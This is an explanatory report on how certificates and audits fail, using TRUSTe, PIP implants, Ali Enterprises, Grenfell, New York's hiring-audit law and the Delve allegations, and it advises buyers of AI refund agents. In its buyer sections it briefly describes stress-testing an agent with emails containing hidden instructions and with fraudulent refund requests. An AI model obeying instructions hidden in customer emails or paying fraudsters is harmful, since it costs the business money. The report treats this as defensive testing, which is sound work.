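The seal's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover all certified sites, not just popular ones, and assume that each site's later behaviour is a fair guide to its earlier behaviour. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good name, and that less scrupulous sites then exploited it while users were slow to notice. AI buyers should be careful about judging a new scheme by its first clients.

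TRUSTe disputed an early version of the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out had left the programme, and that a third had never held the seal and was on TRUSTe's customer list by mistake. The objection about SiteAdvisor has some force, because TRUSTe's rules covered how a site disclosed and used personal data and did not limit how much email it sent or the adware in its downloads. A site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, but few visitors who saw the seal would have known that.

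TRUSTe also seems to have enforced its rules weakly. Edelman found that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of Gratis Internet.

BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, examined applicants in more detail and did better. Only three of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from 2.5% could easily be chance. Its reviews were slow, and it eventually stopped accepting new applicants. TRUSTe, the less careful scheme, had several times as many members.

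In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March, requiring TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and barring it from misrepresenting its certification process.

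TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said that the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal programme* (2014) also quotes his explanation that TRUSTe reviewed most clients with multi-year contracts every other year, when they came up for renewal. TRUSTe had promised annual reviews, although a review every other year might have been adequate for a website that rarely changed.

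The payment comes to less than $200 per missed review, which may be less than a review costs. The FTC's complaint was about work TRUSTe had advertised but not done, so the agency did not have to show that any certified website was bad. A scheme that promises to test AI agents every quarter is making the same kind of commitment.

### Whether certificates improve conduct

Edelman's results may reflect a selection effect, in which companies that seek a certificate already differ from those that don't. Companies with something to hide may have wanted the seal more, so the results don't show that the seal made websites worse.

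Selection can also make a certificate look more effective than it is. A well-run company may find an ISO audit easy because it already keeps good records. Suppose that well-run suppliers average two serious incidents a year, badly run ones average ten, and certification has no effect on either. If 80% of certified suppliers and 40% of uncertified ones are well-run, the certified suppliers will average 3.6 incidents and the others 6.8, so a salesperson could truthfully say that certified suppliers have about half as many incidents.

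A buyer could still use that certificate to choose a supplier, because better-run companies tend to hold it. But a regulator would not prevent any incidents by requiring every supplier to get one. The benefit to buyers might not last, because once the certificate helps suppliers win contracts, badly run ones have more reason to seek it.

Researchers can partly separate selection from improvement by following companies before and after certification and comparing them with similar companies that never sought a certificate. Even then, a company may seek certification in the same year that it hires better managers. Random assignment avoids this problem, so the Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence about cause than the TRUSTe comparison. But the experiment tested a better way of auditing, not whether audited plants pollute less than unaudited ones.

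Selection also occurred in Gujarat. About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and these seem to have included the dirtiest plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues dealt with this by measuring pollution at plants whether or not they had filed. A study of AI certificates should likewise include incidents at suppliers that applied and then withdrew. AIUC-1 is still too new for such a study.

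### What drives demand for AI assurance

Competition between AI standards will reward strictness only if buyers want to know about faults. If buyers mainly want a badge to show their own customers, competition will reward low prices and quick approval. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) offer some evidence of what buyers want, based on interviews with 15 specialists in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards and training. They did the research for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation.

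The interviewees expected regulation and market forces to do the most to turn AI assurance into a profession with shared training and rules. Governments were moving towards deregulation at the time, so professionalization depended more on market forces. Groves and colleagues therefore advise the industry to explain how assurance helps clients enter markets and earn revenue, as well as how it makes them accountable. That advice is sensible for a young industry, but a client that buys assurance to win contracts mostly wants to pass the assessment.

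The interviewees broadly supported certification for assurance professionals but disagreed about who should award it, and they did not expect it to solve every problem. Some thought that technical standards would make assessments more consistent, while others found that standards limited what an assessor could examine. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each view is. The interviewees were also specialists in providing assurance, so their views are a better guide to what the industry expects than to what buyers will pay for.

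Groves and colleagues define independence more strictly than ISO/IEC 17000 does. They reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, though they accept that the line can be unclear in practice. By that definition, a certifier that sells a company an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a second party, and so was every auditor in Gujarat under the old system. A buyer who reads that an agent has passed an "independent third-party audit" should find out who chose the auditor and who paid.

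## Cases in which the paperwork was in order

Certificates for AI agents are too new to have a record of failures, so the most detailed evidence of how certificates fail comes from older markets. The five cases below concern a medical device, a factory, a tower block, software companies and employers. In each case, the company under review or its supplier paid for the assessment.

### PIP breast implants

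Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company whose silicone breast implants at least 300,000 women received. Before PIP could sell the implants in the EU, a notified body had to assess their design and PIP's quality system for making them. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. The design file named an approved medical gel, but from about 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

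TÜV Rheinland examined documents and processes, so its certificate was meaningful only if PIP made the product it had described. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the certifier made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. It never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before inspectors arrived.

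The business records mattered because a factory can hide drums of gel more easily than it can make its purchases match its output. A hypothetical company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, an inspector could work out, without opening an implant, that at least two-thirds of the implants must contain something else.

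Surgeons eventually noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often, and an informant sent the French regulator photographs of the industrial silicone. The regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved gel and took the implants off the market. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

PIP was insolvent by then, so patients looked to the certifier for compensation. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) describes the claim of Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that unannounced visits, product tests and a proper check of the records could have exposed the fraud. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a Toulon court held TÜV Rheinland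 liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while every German court that had considered the question had found it not liable.

Germany's federal court referred Schmitt's case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take the necessary steps to find out. The court also confirmed that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national courts to decide whether patients could sue them directly (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

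The ruling gave certifiers an incentive not to read the records, because a certifier that never reads them is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to do so. But the court was interpreting the directive as written, and it allowed unannounced visits without requiring them. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June. In France the litigation went back and forth until 2021, when the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

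The European Commission had recommended unannounced audits in 2013, and Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes how the judgment then cast doubt on them. Legislators settled the matter in April 2017 with the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It requires at least one unannounced audit every five years, with tests of samples. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, the notified body must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the number of finished products. PIP's fraud lasted about nine years, so the five-year minimum would have guaranteed only one or two surprise visits, but the check on quantities might have exposed the fraud at any annual audit.

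PIP used a different version from the one that its assessor, TÜV Rheinland, had examined. TÜV Rheinland understood its job so narrowly that it was very unlikely to notice.

### The Ali Enterprises factory fire

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Locked doors and barred windows trapped many of them inside. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers child labour, pay, working hours, and health and safety.

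Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, writes the SA8000 standard. The body that accredits the certifiers is now separate but began as a department of the non-profit. RINA relied on a Pakistani company to carry out the audit, and the factory was the client. Each organisation depended on the one below it to report accurately, and only the local auditors had to inspect the doors.

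The requirements were adequate, since a factory with locked exits fails a standard that demands a safe workplace. The certificate was wrong about whether the factory met them. An honest auditor could have missed the locked doors if the factory unlocked them for the audit, but could not have missed the barred windows or the lack of escape routes, which no factory could change temporarily.

An AI supplier could also improve its safeguards only during an audit, for example by assigning extra staff to review refund requests that week. The auditor would see them reading each request carefully, but by the following month one tired employee would be approving everything.

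The fire exposed the failure. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting it after the owners refused to pay extortion money. RINA denied responsibility for the deaths, and the arson is relevant to its defence, since no labour standard can prevent a deliberate attack. But a safe building lets people escape a fire however it starts. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, built a computer reconstruction of the fire in 2018 and concluded that ordinary precautions, such as more exits and a working alarm, would have saved many lives.

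Most of the compensation came from KiK, a German discount retailer that bought most of the factory's output. KiK agreed in 2016 to pay survivors and families $5.15 million, on top of about $1 million it had paid earlier. In 2019, a German court dismissed a lawsuit against KiK because the time limit had passed. RINA took part in mediation in Italy but declined to sign the resulting agreement.

KiK had also commissioned audits of the factory before the fire, so the failure can't be blamed only on the factory's choice of certifier. A bank that tests an agent has its own money at stake, but at Ali Enterprises the workers bore the loss. Neither the factory nor KiK had as strong a reason to test the exits as the workers did.

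### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a block of flats in west London. A refurbishment completed in 2016 added combustible insulation and covered it with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the panels, and 72 people died. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold the panels and the insulation.

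Arconic made the panels. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame or have them folded into trays known as cassettes, which were much more dangerous in a fire. The Inquiry found that Arconic had test data showing this from 2005 and deliberately concealed the danger. In 2008 Arconic obtained a certificate for the product from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier, without giving the BBA the poor cassette results. The builders at Grenfell used cassettes. Arconic denies that it concealed information or misled any certifier.

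Celotex, which made most of the insulation, used a different method. British laboratories test the fire safety of such products by building a large section of wall and setting fire to it. Celotex's first wall failed in early 2014. The second passed after Celotex added fire-resistant boards in critical places. Celotex's marketing then described the wall without mentioning the boards. The Inquiry found that staff at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that ran the test, were complicit in this.

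Even if Celotex had passed its fire test honestly, the result would have been poor evidence about Grenfell. It applied only to the complete wall tested, which had cement-based cladding, while Grenfell's had panels with a plastic core. A test of an AI agent likewise applies only to the complete system tested.

A third manufacturer, Kingspan, supplied a small part of the insulation. It had a genuine pass from 2005, but it changed the product's composition the following year and kept using the old result, even after walls with the new version had failed badly. An AI supplier that swapped the model in its agent and kept advertising last year's test would be doing much the same thing, though perhaps through carelessness.

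The certifiers should have caught some of this. The manufacturers paid the BBA, and the Inquiry found that it had failed to manage the conflict between keeping them as customers and examining their products rigorously. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors, also issued certificates with false or misleading statements about insulation. These certificates were especially harmful because a busy architect could reasonably assume that an expert had checked the claims.

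Accreditation didn't correct the problem. UKAS, the British accreditation body, oversaw both the BBA and the BRE. The Inquiry criticised UKAS for insufficiently rigorous assessments and for placing too much trust in the organisations it assessed. An accreditation body that checks whether a certifier follows its procedures can easily miss that the certifier's data are incomplete. Both layers of review relied on information that the manufacturer had selected, so the second added much less protection than it could have.

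The full story took seven years to emerge and required a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to hand over internal emails. The government accepted the inquiry's findings in February 2025 and promised a single regulator for construction. An ordinary buyer could not have obtained those emails, but could have asked Arconic for every fire test it had run on the panel, including the failures, and treated a refusal as a reason to choose another product.

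### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little people can learn when an audit is missing. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results. The employer or the tool's vendor pays the auditor.

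The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure how well the tool identifies capable employees.

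In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, the first large study of how employers had responded to the law. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audits at 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices for applicants at 13.

The number could be this low without mass disobedience, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score 45% of the weight and an interview 55% can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it decided.

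The 18 audits are therefore compatible with very different compliance rates. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 90% complied. If 100 did, 18% complied, and if all of them did, 5% complied. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit means the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or uses one and considers it exempt.

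Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the penalty for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost more than half a million dollars. That would deter most employers if they expected the city to catch them.

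The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, found in December 2025 that employers had little reason to expect enforcement of New York City's rules on hiring tools. The city's consumer protection department relied largely on complaints and received only two in the first two years. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Many applicants don't know that software rejected them, so even a perfect helpline would have missed most violations.

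The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. They couldn't be certain, because they didn't have all the employers' internal information. But a gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by differences in judgment, and suggests the department hadn't looked very hard.

The requirements caused the main failure here. The law required an audit only from companies that considered themselves covered. A rule requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a short signed statement that it uses no covered tool would have made posting nothing a violation. AIUC-1 has the same problem, because the supplier chooses which agent to submit.

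### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports from accounting firms and information security certificates such as ISO 27001. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the company quickly reached a valuation of $300 million. Its customers have included several AI companies. Delve denies the allegations described here, and Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that they are unproven.

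In December 2025, several hundred customers received an anonymous email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports open to the public. The following March, DeepDelver (2026) published *Delve*, an analysis of those files that accused the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone at a former Delve customer who worked with people at other customers. The author is anonymous and has a grievance, but posted the files, so others can check the counts.

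DeepDelver found 494 SOC 2 reports among 575 files, and 493 of them contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. This figure, the most widely repeated one, is weaker evidence of fraud than it sounds. Delve replies in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that customers adopt a fixed set of controls and auditors supply the templates, so overlapping language is to be expected. That is a reasonable explanation for shared descriptions of common safeguards.

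That explanation is much less convincing for shared test results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports, the kind that include an auditor's tests, had identical test procedures and conclusions. In every one, the auditor supposedly couldn't test the control on changes to key staff because no significant changes had happened. If each company had only a 5% chance of such a change during the period, independent of the others, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than two in a million.

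The same calculation gives weaker evidence against Delve on security incidents. Every report also stated that the company had reported none. If each company had a 1% chance of reporting one, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 did, and DeepDelver accepts that this could have happened. The wording is more suspicious than the result, because the sentence was missing the same word in every report.

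DeepDelver also alleges that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a system description or a signature. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked documents as drafts. Delve says that customers edit a draft, licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and only those auditors issue the final report.

Both sides therefore agree that a draft came before the auditors' tests, but they disagree about whether the auditors then did any real testing. The final reports would help settle this, since real tests of 259 companies should have changed at least some of the draft conclusions. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because they should record which employees, devices and log entries the auditors examined.

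DeepDelver's account of being a customer contains other warning signs. Delve allegedly supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, though the company says these were only templates for customers to correct. A public page listing the customer's security measures was ready when the customer first logged in, before it had done any work. The price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 after the customer mentioned a competitor, and the lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The full $6,000 would have paid the testers only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the customer received only an automated scan.

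By DeepDelver's own account, the customer was partly at fault. It adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to another company's security questions. Some large buyers accepted the report without reading it. Others protected themselves by asking to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment behind it, and the customer lost several deals because it couldn't answer them honestly.

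The Tech reports that on 3 April Delve's founders called the articles a "coordinated smear campaign" and a cyberattack. According to Infinity Compliance (2026), Kaushik apologised the next day for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered every customer a free repeat audit and penetration test, with a new network of auditors. Delve also parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Buyers who had relied on the old reports had good reason to ask for new ones, although the offer of free audits wasn't an admission of fraud.

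ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes a proposed class action in Texas, amended on 5 April, that names Delve alongside Mercor, an AI recruiting company, and the maker of LiteLLM, popular software for connecting to AI models. In March, attackers had put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, and Mercor lost data as a result. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve, and the plaintiffs allege that these were false.

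Even if the plaintiffs can prove that the certificates were false, they will find it hard to show that this caused the attack. The attackers stole the credentials that LiteLLM's maker used to publish its software, which can also happen to a company with an honest SOC 2 report. Mercor itself was not a Delve customer. After the attack, LiteLLM dropped Delve and said it would seek new certification through a competitor. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate, but LiteLLM may just have wanted to reassure its customers.

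The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, says in a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It can act against its members and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators, but it doesn't supervise software companies. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may bear the liability.

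In May the AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for identical reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who sees signs of elevated risk will often compare about five SOC 2 engagements with one another and with the previous year's reports. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are the same for every client, the work doesn't meet professional standards.

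This check is well chosen because copying that is almost impossible to see in one report becomes obvious when two are compared. Two of the 494 leaked reports picked at random had a 99.6% chance of containing the same sentence about security software, and comparing their test results would have taken a few more minutes. But SOC 2 reports are normally confidential, so each buyer sees one supplier's report at a time. If DeepDelver's allegations are true, the confidentiality that protected customers' secrets also hid the copying from buyers.

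### What outsiders could have seen

Some warning signs were available before each failure came to light, though not always to the people who needed them:

| Case | Sign available beforehand | Who could have noticed | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | More ruptures than with other implants | Surgeons, and a regulator that pooled their reports | The implants on sale differed from those in the approved design |
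| Ali Enterprises | Barred windows and too few exits | Anyone who visited the factory | The factory didn't meet the standard, and the auditors missed or ignored it |
| Grenfell Tower | Celotex's test wall had different cladding from the tower | The architects and contractors | The tested products and walls differed from those in use, and certifiers relied on incomplete data |
| Local Law 144 | Very few posted audits | Anyone with a web browser | The requirements let employers decide that they were exempt |
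| Delve, as alleged | A very low price, and a list of security measures that was complete on the first day | Customers | The auditors didn't independently look for faults |

These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight. Plenty of honest audits are cheap, especially for a company with six employees and one product. A cluster of ruptured implants could be a coincidence, and an employer with no posted audit may not use hiring software at all. A buyer who rejected every supplier with one odd feature would soon run out of suppliers, so a warning sign is better used to decide what to investigate next.

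Reputation, accreditation and long-held certificates, which buyers tend to trust, were of little help. TÜV Rheinland and the BRE were well known, and the BBA and RINA were accredited. PIP had held its certificates for years. None of the assessors was obviously less reputable than its competitors, which fits the finding from Gujarat that the same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired them.

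The more useful checks compared a document with evidence that its author hadn't prepared for the comparison. Invoices for gel could have contradicted PIP's design file, and a list of the materials in Grenfell's walls could have shown that Celotex's test didn't apply. At Delve, one customer's report served as a check on another's. In New York, the Comptroller's auditors compared their own conclusions about 32 companies with the city's.

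A buyer can make similar comparisons for an AI agent. Suppose the supplier of the refund agent says that a person carefully reviews every refund above $500. If the agent proposes 2,000 of these a day and a careful review takes three minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours a day. Two reviewers on eight-hour shifts have only 16 hours, which leaves an average of less than 30 seconds per refund. Even if the approval log were complete and every signature genuine, the reviewers could not be checking every refund as carefully as the supplier says.

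### An inspection that worked

PIP had failed a serious inspection before it began the worst of its fraud. In the late 1990s it also sold saline-filled implants in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent an inspector to the French factory in May 2000, while TÜV Rheinland's certificates were in force. The following month the agency sent PIP a warning letter that listed at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. PIP never obtained American approval for the implants and lost the US market.

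The FDA had several advantages over TÜV Rheinland. PIP hadn't chosen the FDA and couldn't replace it with a more lenient inspector. The agency could also keep the product off the market, so PIP couldn't treat a bad result as a private matter between itself and a contractor. And the FDA published its letter, so competitors, surgeons and other regulators could read it.

The FDA's inspection concerned a different type of implant and took place before PIP filled most of its silicone implants with industrial gel, so it didn't uncover the later fraud. It did find serious manufacturing problems at the factory, which TÜV Rheinland's certificate was supposed to rule out. European regulators had no procedure requiring a certifier to explain why it had reached a different conclusion, and PIP went on selling implants in Europe for almost ten more years.

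## What buyers can require, with a worked comparison

The FDA could keep PIP's implants off the American market until PIP satisfied its inspectors. A buyer of an AI agent has similar but weaker power until it signs the contract. A vendor that wants the sale has good reason to share test results and accept inconvenient terms. The vendor has much less reason to do so once its agent is handling a shop's refunds and switching to a rival would take months.

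### Four checks before any close reading

The buyer should start by writing down what the agent will do, which tools it will have and what the worst plausible failure would cost. The shop, for example, wants an agent that reads orders and pays refunds of up to $500 by itself. It worries most about fraudsters draining its account and about leaks of customer records. It can then put every certificate, report and proof through four quick checks:

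1. Does the scope match the agent on offer? The buyer compares the product, release, model version and tools with those in the contract.
2. Is the document current, and does its issuer confirm it? The buyer contacts the issuer through the issuer's own website, not through a link on the certificate. For an accredited certificate, it also looks up whether the accreditation body recognises the certifier for that standard.
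3. Can the buyer read the full report? A vendor may reasonably ask for a confidentiality agreement first.
4. Is the assessor independent? Vendors pay nearly all assessors, so payment alone can't settle this. The buyer can ask whether the assessor helped to build the agent or fix its faults, and whether it earns more if the vendor passes.

These checks come first because a document's other strengths can't make up for failing one. An audit of a different agent, however good, doesn't cover the agent being bought. A failed check counts against the document, but not necessarily against the vendor. A test by the vendor's own staff fails the fourth check but is still useful as a self-declaration.

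A certificate issued in June may rest on tests from February. RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026) advises buyers to ask for the date of the underlying evidence.

### What each claim needs behind it

The buyer can then weigh the documents that remain. Vendors mostly make four kinds of claim, and each needs a different document to support it:

| Claim | Minimum document | What vendors often send instead |
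|---|---|---|
| "Certified" | The certificate with its full scope, and the auditor's report. For ISO/IEC 42001, also the list of controls that the vendor left out, with its reasons | A logo or press release |
| "Proved" | The theorem in plain language, its assumptions, proof files that an outsider can build, and tests that link the proof to the release on sale | A count of theorems |
| "Compliant" | A clause-by-clause table that gives the version of the law, who owes each duty and the evidence for each | A crosswalk by topic |
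| "Tested" | A report that covers every round and states the version, tools, scenarios, number of runs, scoring rule and tester | A number of tests passed |

RockCyber grades evidence by who produced it and what they could see. It ranks an outside assessment of the whole organisation highest, if the assessor had access to non-public information. An assurance case ranks second. In it, the vendor lists its claims, the evidence for each and a plan for keeping them true. Model cards, which are developers' own descriptions of their models, rank last.

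This ranking makes sense for judging a company that trains frontier models. But a shop buying one agent should rank a test of that exact agent above an assessment of the organisation, because only the test can show whether a customer can persuade the agent to pay them $600. An assurance case is worth requesting from any vendor. A competent vendor might write a short one in an afternoon, and the buyer can easily spot an empty row in it.

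### Two offers for the same job

Suppose the shop receives 200 refund requests a day and has two offers at about the same price.

Vendor A has an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers how it develops customer-service agents. It has also published its own protocol, with a machine-checked proof that no refund above $500 goes out without a recorded approval. Nobody outside the company has tested the agent.

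Vendor B has an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent and the results of an October retest, in which the agent had no serious failures in 1,200 scenarios. In November, B moved the agent to a new model because the old model's developer was retiring it.

| Check | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The certificate covers the organisation, and the proof covers one payment rule | Right agent, earlier model |
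| Current and confirmed | Yes for the certificate, but only A vouches for the protocol | Yes |
| Full report | The audit report is available, but no outside test report exists | The October results are available, but not those of earlier rounds |
| Independent assessor | Yes for the certificate, no for the protocol | Yes for the audit firm, but AIUC may have tested an agent that it helped to fix |

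Neither offer is good enough yet. Vendor A has no evidence of how its agent behaves. Its proof could be correct and the agent could still pay a fraudster two refunds of $300 or read out another customer's address. Vendor B has evidence of behaviour, but for a model it no longer uses, and it hasn't shown that anything outside the model limits payments.

The shop should ask A for the assumptions behind the proof, the tests that link the proof to the current release, and a trial account that an outside tester can use to attack the agent. It should ask B to have the 1,200 scenarios run again on the new model and to supply the results of every round. It should also find out how much AIUC's staff helped B prepare.

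The shop can fill one of these gaps itself. Its payment provider may be able to block unapproved refunds that total more than $500 on one order or $5,000 in one day. These limits would work with either vendor's agent and give the shop most of what A's proof offers. The shop can't replace B's adversarial tests as easily, because attacking an agent well takes skill and time.

The shop should therefore provisionally choose B, provided the new model does as well as the old one and the agent passes a trial on the shop's own cases. If the shop runs 300 different past complaints through the agent and finds no wrong payments, a failure rate of up to 1% is still possible. At that rate the agent would make two wrong payments a day, and with the limit on each order they would cost at most $1,000. Fraudsters who learn the agent's weaknesses could cause far more wrong payments, so the shop also needs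 the daily limit.

Several answers would change the choice:

| If the shop learns that | It should |
|---|---|
| B won't repeat the tests, or the new model follows instructions hidden in customers' emails | Choose A if its agent passes an outside test, and otherwise keep looking |
| Refunds go through the vendor's payment account, so the shop can't set its own limit | Prefer A, if A can link its proof to the current release and its agent passes the trial |
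| A has now paid for an outside adversarial test of the current release, and the results are good | Prefer A, which would then have both a proved limit and evidence of behaviour |
| Neither vendor will allow a trial | Buy neither |

Vendor A's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hardly affects the result. The shop mainly needs Vendor B's managers to report incidents and warn it of changes, and it can require both in the contract. Zeltser advises buyers to check whether the holder of an AIUC-1 certificate also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because AIUC-1 doesn't certify the management system around the agent. That is good advice for a bank that will depend on a vendor for years.

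### A buyer with no specialists

A shop with six employees can't examine Lean files or commission an adversarial test, but it can do the four checks by email. If the vendor ignores those emails before the sale, the shop can expect worse service afterwards.

The owner can then spend an afternoon testing a trial version with 20 awkward requests taken from real complaints. The requests should include a false claim about a broken kettle, a request for two refunds on one order and an email that contains instructions to the agent. The owner should check the payment record after each one. Twenty clean results can't rule out a failure rate of 14%, so this test will catch only glaring faults.

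The small shop should therefore rely more on limiting what the agent can do. It could let the agent draft refunds for an employee to send, or cap the agent's payments at $50 each and $200 a day. With the daily cap, the shop could lose at most $1,400 a week to bad payments, however poor the vendor's evidence was. The shop should also give the agent access only to recent orders, since a payment cap doesn't prevent a data leak.

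RockCyber suggests two further steps for buyers whose vendors have no outside evidence. The buyer can interview the vendor's engineers and managers about what each did to make the system safe, and it can record the remaining risk with a named owner and a trigger for reviewing it again. RockCyber goes too far in calling a vendor with no evidence and an honest risk acceptance safer than one with a thick binder and a six-month-old certificate, because writing down a risk doesn't reduce it and an old certificate at least shows that an outsider once did an assessment.

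Small buyers can also pool their money. If 40 shops that use the same agent each paid $500, they could hire a tester for $20,000. The tester would work for the buyers, and all 40 would see the report.

### Why the Pentagon stopped relying on contractors' word

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has tried both self-declaration and outside assessment on a large scale. It relies on about 200,000 companies, according to Congress's auditor, GAO (2026). Since 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to follow NIST's security requirements, and for eight years the department largely let them report their own compliance.

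*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2022 review in which the Defense Department's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. The sample is small and may not have been random. But if half of all contractors had complied, the chance of finding ten randomly chosen ones all in violation would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

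The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors met the requirements. Phase I began in November 2025 and still allowed self-assessment. Under Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, many contractors would have needed an assessment from an accredited outside organisation before they could compete for work. The assessors would have read policies and technical records, interviewed employees and tested selected security measures.

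The Department of War suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026, before it started, mainly because of the cost to small businesses. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains that officials must remove the outside-assessment requirement from active solicitations. For now, contractors with the sensitive information must assess themselves against 110 requirements every three years and affirm their compliance every year. The government also assesses some of these contractors itself.

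The suspension isn't evidence that self-assessment works. When the department asked contractors for their views, more than half of the 1,100-plus responses supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), but contractors have an interest in avoiding the expense. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC's assessors and has the opposite interest, maintains that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". The inspector general's findings support that view, at least on the failure of self-reporting. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, more persuasively criticizes CMMC for focusing too much on assessments at a single point in time, an objection that applies even more strongly to AI agents.

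The programme also had too few assessors. CSIS counts 92 approved organisations in late 2025, and GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* estimates that up to 70,000 contractors might need them. Because certificates last three years, each organisation would have had to complete about one assessment every working day to assess them all. The department could have issued waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the aim of verifying contractors' security. Before requiring AIUC-1 certificates, a buyer should find out how long vendors wait for an audit, or it may have to exempt most of them.

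### What a false statement costs

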